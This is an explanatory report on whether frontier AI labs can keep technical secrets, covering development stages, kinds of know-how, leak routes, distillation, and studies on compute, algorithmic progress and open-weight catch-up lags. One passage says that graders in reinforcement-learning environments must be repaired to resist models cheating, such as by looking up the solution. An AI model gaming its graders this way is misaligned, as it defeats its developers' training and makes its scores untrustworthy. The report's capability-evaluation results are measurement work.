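# Whether Frontier AI Labs Can Keep Technical Secrets

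## What does a frontier AI lab have to keep secret?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Their main products are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, computer code or actions on a computer. Building one takes large amounts of computation (compute) and data, and knowledge of how to turn them into a working system. A rival can buy chips and gather data, but it has to discover the knowledge itself or get it from someone who has it. How long a lab can keep rivals from acquiring that knowledge affects the value of its research. Governments also care because the same knowledge helps other countries build powerful AI.

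### From raw data to a working product

A language model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called model weights, that are set during training. Development has four stages, from data to deployment, and at each one the developer learns things a competitor would like to know.

Developers start by collecting text: they crawl the public web, license archives, pay people to write new material, reuse conversations from their own products and generate synthetic text with existing models. Then they remove duplicates and junk and decide on the data mixture, which is how much of each kind of text to use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, points out that filtering choices alone can materially change how well the finished model performs.

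Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block a California law that requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. xAI claims that the sources, sizes and types of its datasets, and how they serve the model's purpose, are trade secrets, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. It also argues that developers spend heavily to find good sources that competitors are not using, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Goodwin (2026). These are a litigant's claims about its own assets. In March 2026 a federal court accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's pleading too general and abstract, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide.

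Next comes pretraining, the first large training run. The training software takes a stretch of text, has the model predict the next word, compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer likelier. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The secrets here concern the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and the training recipe, which is the set of procedures that keeps a huge run stable and economical. Techniques that are now public give an idea of the kind:

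- A mixture-of-experts architecture sends each piece of text through only part of the network, which saves calculation.
- Mixed-precision training stores many numbers with fewer digits, which saves memory and time.
- Gradient clipping caps the size of any single adjustment, so that one odd batch of text cannot wreck the run.
- The "Chinchilla" result of 2022 concerned budgeting. For a fixed amount of compute, many developers would have done better to train a smaller model on more text.

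A lab also learns what does not work, and anyone who obtains its record of failed experiments can avoid repeating expensive ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its model DeepSeek-V3 at $5.6 million. It said this figure excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare the figure with an analysts' estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since a company uses its chips for many models over several years. But the final run evidently cost far less than the research and hardware it depended on, and a rival who knew the finished recipe and which approaches had failed could avoid much of that research.

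A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so the third stage, post-training, teaches it to. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's preferences between answers. More recently, labs have relied on tasks that a computer can grade.

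Those tasks run inside reinforcement-learning environments. One might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with an instruction to build a table of revenue by region and a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the tasks and graders are hard to get right. If every attempt at a task fails, or every attempt succeeds, the scores contain no information, so several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time. Graders also need many rounds of repair to withstand cheating, such as a model looking up the solution. A lab would rather keep its choice of tasks, their difficulty and the design of its graders secret.

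Single tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000, and two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Part of that premium must repay the vendor for the sales it gives up. Some labs build environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, since an outside vendor at least knows what a lab ordered. Post-training, the stage that uses these environments, also seems to be growing more important. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes capability improvements as coming increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

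Finally, the lab has to run the model for its customers at a tolerable cost. Engineers round the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits in less memory (quantization). They group requests from different users to keep the chips busy. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model only checks them. Engineers also write scaffolding, the software that connects a model to search engines and other tools. Public versions of all these techniques exist, but a lab keeps its own better versions secret.

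What labs decline to publish suggests what they consider sensitive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. It found that, among the inputs to a model, companies were least open about training data and training compute. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall may be partly due to changes in the indicators, but some developers did withhold facts they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies may also have legal reasons for secrecy. Anthropic settled one copyright suit for $1.5 billion, and a company that fears such suits has reason to withhold information about its data, regardless of what competitors might learn from it.

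### Weights, insights and tacit knowledge

The secrets differ in kind as well as in stage. Model weights are a file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

An algorithmic insight is harder to define. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term for novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve the efficiency, performance or deployability of AI systems, or some similar desirable feature. They exclude weights, raw datasets and compute. They also exclude what the whole field already knows, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for calculating how to adjust each weight), unless a company has packaged it into a proprietary implementation. Under this definition, a new method of cleaning data at scale is an insight, but xAI's datasets are not.

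The RAND study sorts insights into three classes. Training insights cover the data and pretraining stages, and have historically brought large and durable gains. Post-training insights can raise a model's capability sharply at low cost. Inference insights make a finished model cheaper or faster to run, or get better answers out of it. The classes overlap, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) appears both as a training method and as a way to cut running costs. The classification is based on a literature scan and the judgement of 20 experts, and it does not measure how much any particular insight is worth.

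Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that people hold but have not written down, such as knowing which experiments fail and why, or what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as one form an insight can take. Nobody can copy it from a server, but employees can take it with them when they leave. DeepSeek again shows the skill involved in combining existing ideas. In the University of Technology Sydney article *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said that many of the company's engineering tricks were not new, but that combining them successfully into a cutting-edge model was a remarkable feat.

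### A sentence and a codebase

How hard an insight is to protect depends on its form, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe using six characteristics. Size, access, medium and observability affect its security, while transferability and shelf life affect how much an outsider would want it.

Two examples illustrate opposite ends of the range. Suppose only one lab still knew the Chinchilla result, that a fixed amount of compute is better used to train a smaller model on more text. Suppose the same lab also has a custom training pipeline, tens of thousands of lines of code that turn raw data into a finished model.

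The Chinchilla rule is short enough that an employee could pass it on in conversation without copying any files. The pipeline is too large to recite, so a thief has to take the code itself, which gives the lab some chance of noticing.

Access means the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs, and by this measure the pipeline looks harder to keep secret than the rule. Only the people who plan training runs need the rule, though anyone who sees the planned model size and the amount of text could work it out. Many engineers have to run and repair the pipeline, and any of them might talk or lose a laptop.

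The medium is whatever holds the insight. The rule is held in people's memories, in chat messages and perhaps on a slide. The pipeline is mostly in code repositories, where a company can record who opens what. But it is also in documentation and in the memories of the people who maintain it, so restricting access to the repository isn't enough to keep it secret.

Observability is how much outsiders can infer about a secret. A model's speed and published benchmark results hint at its architecture, so a competitor might suspect the Chinchilla rule. The pipeline is almost invisible, since customers see only its output. Some ideas cannot stay secret after a product launch. Once a company sells a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before its answer, everybody knows that such models are possible and worth building.

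The rule is easier to transfer than the pipeline because it applies to nearly any lab's language models. The pipeline is built around its owner's chips, file formats and habits, so a rival would probably reuse only parts of it.

How long a secret stays valuable depends on how soon better methods replace it and how soon someone else finds it independently. The Chinchilla rule might stay useful for years, but any competitor could find it by running its own experiments on model size. Engineers must keep rewriting the pipeline as chips and methods change, but rivals won't arrive at the same code by chance and can only write an equivalent.

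Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Their workshop participants thought the idea was so compact that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

### What a thief could do with it

A stolen weight file is useful at once. The thief can run the model, fine-tune it and sell its services without doing any further research. But the file is one model, and it ages as newer ones appear. (It can also reveal some of the methods behind it.)

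A stolen method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, though it gives the thief nothing to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a thief who had obtained the core techniques of RLHF before researchers described them publicly would have had no product to deploy, but could have made each later generation of their own language models much more usable.

Only someone with the compute, data and engineers to train models can use a stolen training method. Suppose the method halves the compute needed for a given result. A lab with 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of training compute) could then get results that would otherwise take 2 × 10²⁶. A thief with 10²⁴ FLOP could get results that would otherwise take 2 × 10²⁴, which is still a factor of 50 below what the lab could do without the method. Such a thief might do better to sell the secret to a larger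 developer.

### How know-how leaves, and when it doesn't have to

Know-how leaves a lab in three main ways. Labs publish it in papers and product announcements. Employees take it to new jobs or let it slip in conversation. Outsiders learn it by studying the finished product. Hackers and spies can also get it by other means, and RAND lists many attacks they could use.

Distillation by an outsider is a way of studying a product. The outsider sends many questions to a rival's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. Its model picks up some of the stronger model's behaviour, but the outsider gets neither the weights nor the recipe that produced them, so it may have to repeat the process when a better model comes out.

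Two labs' products can match because know-how leaked from one to the other or because the second lab found the same method by its own research, so a match alone does not prove a leak. Leakage in the wide sense includes know-how that reached the rival through a published paper. The argument over DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 shows how hard it can be to tell leakage from independent discovery. In January 2025 David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning that it had trained its own model on their outputs, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025). Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought that DeepSeek had added new ideas to other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek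 AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the machine-learning researcher Lewis Tunstall looked at other labs' later attempts to replicate the method and concluded that it probably works well enough without OpenAI's outputs, though he could not be certain that DeepSeek had used none.

A rival can also catch up without a new idea by buying more chips and running a known method at a larger scale. Better security would not prevent that or independent discovery. If several competitors are already running similar experiments, even a perfectly kept secret lasts only until one of them gets the same result.

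## How much of a lab's lead rests on secret methods?

A lab whose models beat its rivals' may know something they don't, or it may just have more chips. The difference matters for secrecy because a leak can give away methods but not chips. Well-informed people disagree about which advantage is larger.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, that labs' secrets are valuable. He wrote that the algorithmic breakthroughs then under way would in a few years "matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster" (a cluster is the set of connected chips that trains a model). He based this on a trend in compute efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. He estimated that it improved by a factor of about 3.2 a year, which compounds to 10 in two years and 100 in four. By comparison, he thought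 American export controls on chips perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese labs.

Many companies had fairly good models in 2024. Aschenbrenner thought this was because researchers had until recently published everything, so any company with enough money could build one. The leading labs had since stopped publishing, and he expected the gaps between them to widen, along with their lead over open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. He also expected labs to run short of text to train on, after which extra compute would not help a lab that lacked the next method.

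Buck takes the opposite view in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He is a safety researcher who works outside the labs and talks often with people inside them. He doesn't think the labs have much "secret sauce", mainly because open-weight models are not far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data. He guesses that a job inside a lab would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. But his guess is about information useful for making AI go well, and a competitor might value a lab's training methods quite differently.

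The closeness of open-weight models can also be interpreted in other ways. Buck says in a footnote that their developers probably used a lot of distillation, so the gap in capability understates the gap in methods. One commenter under his post had the impression that labs keep many secrets from the public, and that far more know-how passes between labs than from labs to open developers. If so, either distillation explains much of why open-weight models are so close, or the secrets aren't worth very much.

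Benchmark scores can make a gap between models look small. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test scored out of 100%, cheap models eventually converge with expensive ones. Yet a model that scores 99% makes half as many errors as one that scores 98%, and by the paper's calculation, halving the errors takes roughly 90 times the training compute. Someone who needs a model to complete long chains of work without a mistake would notice the difference.

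### The evidence from 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to measure the two advantages directly. They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They corrected the scores for lucky guesses and converted them to log-odds. For a score y, the log-odds are ln(y / (1 − y)), so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

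They then fitted one equation to all the models:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect is progress that the whole field shares. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the paper's title, is how far a company's models exceed what their compute and date predict. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which takes a model from 50% to about 69%. Any other effect can be converted to an amount of compute by dividing it by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result. The last period (July 2024 to March 2025) has an effect of 0.69 relative to the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives about 0.87, and 10 to that power is about 7.5. Shared progress between the two periods therefore had the same effect as using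 about 7.5 times the compute.

The same conversion applies to developers, whom Mertens and colleagues compare with a baseline group of small ones. They estimate that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as compute-efficient as that group and Microsoft is 60.5 times as efficient. If a small developer's model scores 50%, DeepSeek's advantage would add 0.29 log-odds and raise the score to about 57%, while Microsoft's would add 1.41 and raise it to about 80%.

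These differences are large, but differences in compute are larger. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, at 30.2%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 84.6%, which used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while model-specific factors subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. By this accounting, compute explains 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The researchers summarise compute's share at the frontier as 80–90%.

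Methods matter much more below the frontier. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% was Google's Flan-UL2. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and effects specific to the developer contributed about equally to the reduction. So a lab's private methods seem to have helped it more with making low-compute models than with making the best one.

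Even after allowing for developer and date, the major developers' models at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Some of that spread must come from specialisation and from experiments that went well or badly. The spread suggests that a lab's recipe is less like a fixed multiplier than the phrase "secret sauce" implies, and that someone who stole the recipe for one model might get a poor recipe.

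### Testing the result

Compute is the weakest input, because closed labs rarely disclose it. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as subject to substantial uncertainty. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses about 2 × 10²⁶, a twentieth of that.

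As a check, they removed those 16 models and reran the analysis. DeepSeek-V3 then became the top model, and compute was still the largest contributor to its advance over Llama 2, at 1.5 log-odds. But their compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, looks too high. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* quotes an Epoch AI estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ for a later version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The likely cause is that their formula multiplies the amount of text by the total number of weights, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only some of its weights at a time. With the lower figure, compute would contribute about 0.5 log-odds to a total gain of 1.8, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. A full re-estimate would change the coefficients too, but the check is less reassuring than it first appears.

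The main result compares a model from 2023 with one from 2025, but a lab's lead is a gap between contemporaries. The study's numbers also allow a rough comparison of GPT-4.5 with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.2%, a gap of 0.7 log-odds. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used 63 times as much compute, which by itself predicts a gap of 1.4. If both of the lower figures are right, the factor is 53 and the prediction hardly changes. Either way, OpenAI's extra compute more than accounts for its lead on this test, and DeepSeek got more out of each unit of compute. This is evidence against a decisive secret at OpenAI in early 2025, though it comes from only one pair of models, and DeepSeek may have had help from other labs' outputs.

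The developer effects do not isolate secret methods either. Mertens and colleagues say that they also include high-quality datasets, "teacher" models and good engineering. A small model that a company distils from its own large one looks very efficient because nobody counts the teacher's compute. In an early example from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. The same article mentions Microsoft's small Phi models as an example of what synthetic data can do. Microsoft's factor of 60.5 probably owes a good deal to such data, and a rival could not reproduce it from a description of the method alone.

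The developer effects are very imprecise for the labs this question is mostly about. They convert to factors of about 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic and 13 for xAI, but none of the three differs significantly from the small developers. OpenAI's point estimate is about 4.6 times DeepSeek's, but the standard error on OpenAI's effect is larger than the gap between the two labs' effects.

Estimates of how much compute contributes can also suffer from selection bias. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that labs choose how much compute to spend after seeing, in small experiments, how good their methods are. If a lab scales up only when its methods are good, good methods and big training runs occur together, and a regression can attribute gains from the methods to compute. Developer fixed effects remove part of this bias, but not the part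 that arises when a lab's methods improve during the period.

The results also change with the sample. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 log-odds, so shared progress converts to a factor of about 51. Among the 61 smaller models, the factor is about 1.7. Estimates from samples of this size are imprecise, but a range from 2 to 50 means that methods could matter a lot at the top end.

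On a second benchmark, MATH Level 5, which consists of hard competition problems, compute still explained about three-quarters of frontier performance. But shared progress rose to a factor of 11 and the spread between models from the same developers rose to a factor of 186, so methods seem to matter more in mathematics.

It is doubtful that the finding holds for 2026 models. The sample ends in March 2025, before labs had widely scaled up reinforcement learning, and it leaves out reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues included ten of them, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. Labs now put much of their effort into reinforcement-learning tasks, graders and synthetic data, which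 they don't publish and which aren't counted in pretraining compute. The study is fair evidence that scale drove the best MMLU-Pro scores up to early 2025, but its 80–90% figure doesn't reliably describe the labs' leads today.

### How fast do methods improve?

Another way to value secrets is to estimate how much a lab would lose if it missed a year of progress in methods. Researchers measure this progress by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year.

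*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, provides the estimate that later work starts from. It studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Aschenbrenner's estimate of half an order of magnitude a year is close to this. The shared progress in Mertens and colleagues' study works out at a factor of about 3.5 a year, although all of it occurred between their first and second periods and none between the second and third.

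Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure for more recent models. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then estimated how capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. Only three generations of Meta's Llama models provided enough data for that step. They used the result to separate newer models' gains from compute and their gains from better recipes. Their central estimate is a factor of 6 a year, but the three Llama families individually give factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

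MIRI's post uses a simpler method, tracking how the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each level on a capability index falls over time. From models released between 2023 and 2025, MIRI estimates that this amount fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages the levels. Taking other evidence into account, the author expects a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

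Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The 2024 paper covers only pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues include some post-training but try to leave out distilled models. MIRI includes both post-training and distillation because it wants to know how soon followers can reach a level that someone else has already reached. Followers have an easier job because they know that level is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs.

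The methods also have different weaknesses. MIRI's selects the model that used the least training compute at each level, so an underestimate of one model's compute can set the trend. Its rates for individual levels range from about 2 to about 30,000 a year, which one critic in the comments took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic added that newer models may have been trained for the tests, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when they answer. The 2024 paper has the selection problem described earlier. According to Epoch AI, correcting for it could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

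All these figures assume that a method helps small and big training runs equally, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the methods that mattered most help big runs more. They removed known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most changes were worth less than a factor of 2, and all of them together less than 10. The big exception was the change from the older LSTM architecture, which reads text one step at a time, to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 8 at one level of performance to 29 at a better one.

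The researchers then extrapolated to the compute of 2023 models and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Two changes supplied 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the transformer (352-fold) and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text (3.7-fold). Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude of compute, and the experiments do not cover post-training.

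Google published both ideas, so the largest gains of the period did not stay secret for long. But Buck reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind's paper came out. Based on Gundlach and colleagues' figures, this gave them a temporary private advantage of less than a factor of 4.

### What is a year of secrets worth?

If a lab keeps a year of progress secret and its rival's methods don't improve, the rival can still catch up by using more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, the rival would need the following times to reach the leader's current level.

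| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year (range) | Time to match it with compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 7 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, distilled models excluded | 6× (1–50×) | 13 months |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | All training | 10× (2–50×) | 17 months |
| MIRI, overall expectation | Catch-up, distillation included | 20× (2–200×) | 22 months |

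These times are upper limits, because no lab keeps all of the field's progress to itself. The yearly rates include published ideas, better data and gains that every lab made separately. If MIRI's number is right and followers can match a capability with a twentieth of the compute after one year, the leader's advantage in that capability shrinks quickly, however well it guards the original method.

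Comparing labs at the same moment gives a better idea of what private methods are worth. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, and GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute, according to Epoch AI, which cautions that this may not reflect a real difference in software. Mertens and colleagues estimate a similar gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek, though their estimate is very uncertain. A fivefold gap equals about 11 months of progress if methods improve sixfold a year, or about 6 months if they improve twentyfold.

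Aschenbrenner's factor of 100 would take roughly four years of secrets at his own rate, with no leak and no rival finding the same things. Nothing in the measurements suggests that any lab has managed that. His lower figure of 10 is more plausible, and one case fits it. OpenAI had the work behind its first reasoning model, o1, by November 2023 and released the model in September 2024, so Buck counts ten months of secrecy. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10 on science and mathematics benchmarks. By that estimate, a rival without the method would have needed about ten times the compute to get the same scores from ordinary models. On still harder problems, it might not have succeeded with any amount of compute it could afford, which was Aschenbrenner's point about the next method.

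Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods has helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones, because the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. The competitors with the most compute would therefore gain the most from a leaked method, but they are also the most able to discover it themselves.

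## How quickly do rivals reproduce a new capability?

Another way to judge the value of labs' secrets is to measure the catch-up lag, which is the time between the first model to reach a capability and a rival's model that matches it. A short lag means that the leader was alone in the market only briefly, but like any other match between two labs' products, it does not prove a leak.

Most published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through services the developer controls. The leading open-weight models of 2026 come mostly from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). These companies have much less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, so their models' lag behind closed ones reflects a shortage of chips as well as know-how.

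### What counts as a match

Researchers can judge whether a rival has matched a capability with an index that combines many tests, a single benchmark, or a fixed task such as breaking into a particular computer network.

The best-known estimate based on a capability index comes from Epoch AI, which found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and measured the lag from the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted the open model as level with an earlier leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

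That rule is lenient. When they required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the older leader's, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). On the central scores, it was therefore at least five months behind. But the uncertainty range for its score runs from 148 to 159, so it may match newer models.

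The average gap in score was 8 points. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The same index can therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months.

A rival can also match a recent model while remaining well behind the best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis to calculate that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51, while the best closed model already scored 60.

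How far behind rivals appear on a single benchmark depends heavily on what it tests. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that the model had "all but erased" the American lead.

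Five days later the British and American governments' testing institutes published their own results for Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test of writing software exploits, the strongest models gained full control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

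Even on a fixed task, whether a rival has caught up depends on what counts as success. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times out of ten. Kimi K3 has matched the closed models that can complete the attack if one success is enough, but not if reliability matters.

Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. Suppose a task has 32 steps and a single mistake ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish about 52% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 94% of the time would finish about 14%, though the two would score only four percentage points apart on a benchmark of single steps.

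The British institute AISI found this pattern in an earlier set of tests. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking exercises as the best closed models from four months before it. On the network The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was five months behind on the exercises, and on the network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not led even when it was new. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

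### Do benchmarks understate the gap?

In its technical report, DeepSeek rates V4 Pro, its April 2026 model, about level with American models that were then two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model and found it about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before it saw the results. It combined them with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

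p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's capability. CAISI finds the capabilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit all the results, then rescales the capabilities so that each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

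Almost all of that difference came from the harder tests. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%. On a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%. Both models scored 96% or more on all three mathematics tests.

Training for public tests may partly explain why models score closer together on them, but V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's public hacking benchmark (32% against 71%). Scores on other public benchmarks are close partly because they are near the maximum.

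*How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar split with a different method. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from when the first closed model crossed a threshold to when the first open model did. Open models were 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones.

The private figures may be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can make a model look worse than it is. Some of the "private" tests are also less private for closed models than for open ones, since OpenAI had access to material from one of them. Faulty hosting probably doesn't explain CAISI's result, though, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it rented itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's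 published scores as a check.

Later measurements also put the lag at four months or more. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was about level with a six-month-old model overall and a four-month-old one on hacking. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026) and 6–7 months on a combined hacking index (October 2026).

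For general capability, six to eight months therefore seems a better estimate of the lag than four. Even this could understate the gap in what labs know, because it measures the time between public releases. Leading labs sometimes hold back their best models, and OpenAI had the work behind o1 many months before customers saw it.

All these figures also cover only gaps that a follower has already closed. AISI warns that GLM-5.2's result does not predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded.

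### The gap between the leading labs

Published lag figures rarely compare the closed labs with one another. The scores and dates in Epoch AI's index allow a rough comparison.

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6, and Meta's Muse Spark reached 155.1 in April. The uncertainty ranges are several points wide, so the order of these models means little. But the three leading labs appear to have been within weeks of each other that winter, and Meta, with its very large budget, was perhaps two months behind.

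Release dates make this comparison unreliable. A lab can hold a finished model until a competitor launches, or rush one out, so labs that launch on the same day may have discovered their methods at different times. An index also hides specialities, because two labs with equal totals may each have a useful method that the other lacks.

### Shorter than it used to be

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, an open-weight model of the same size that Meta described as comparable to GPT-3. The delay was 23 months, even though OpenAI's paper had set out the architecture.

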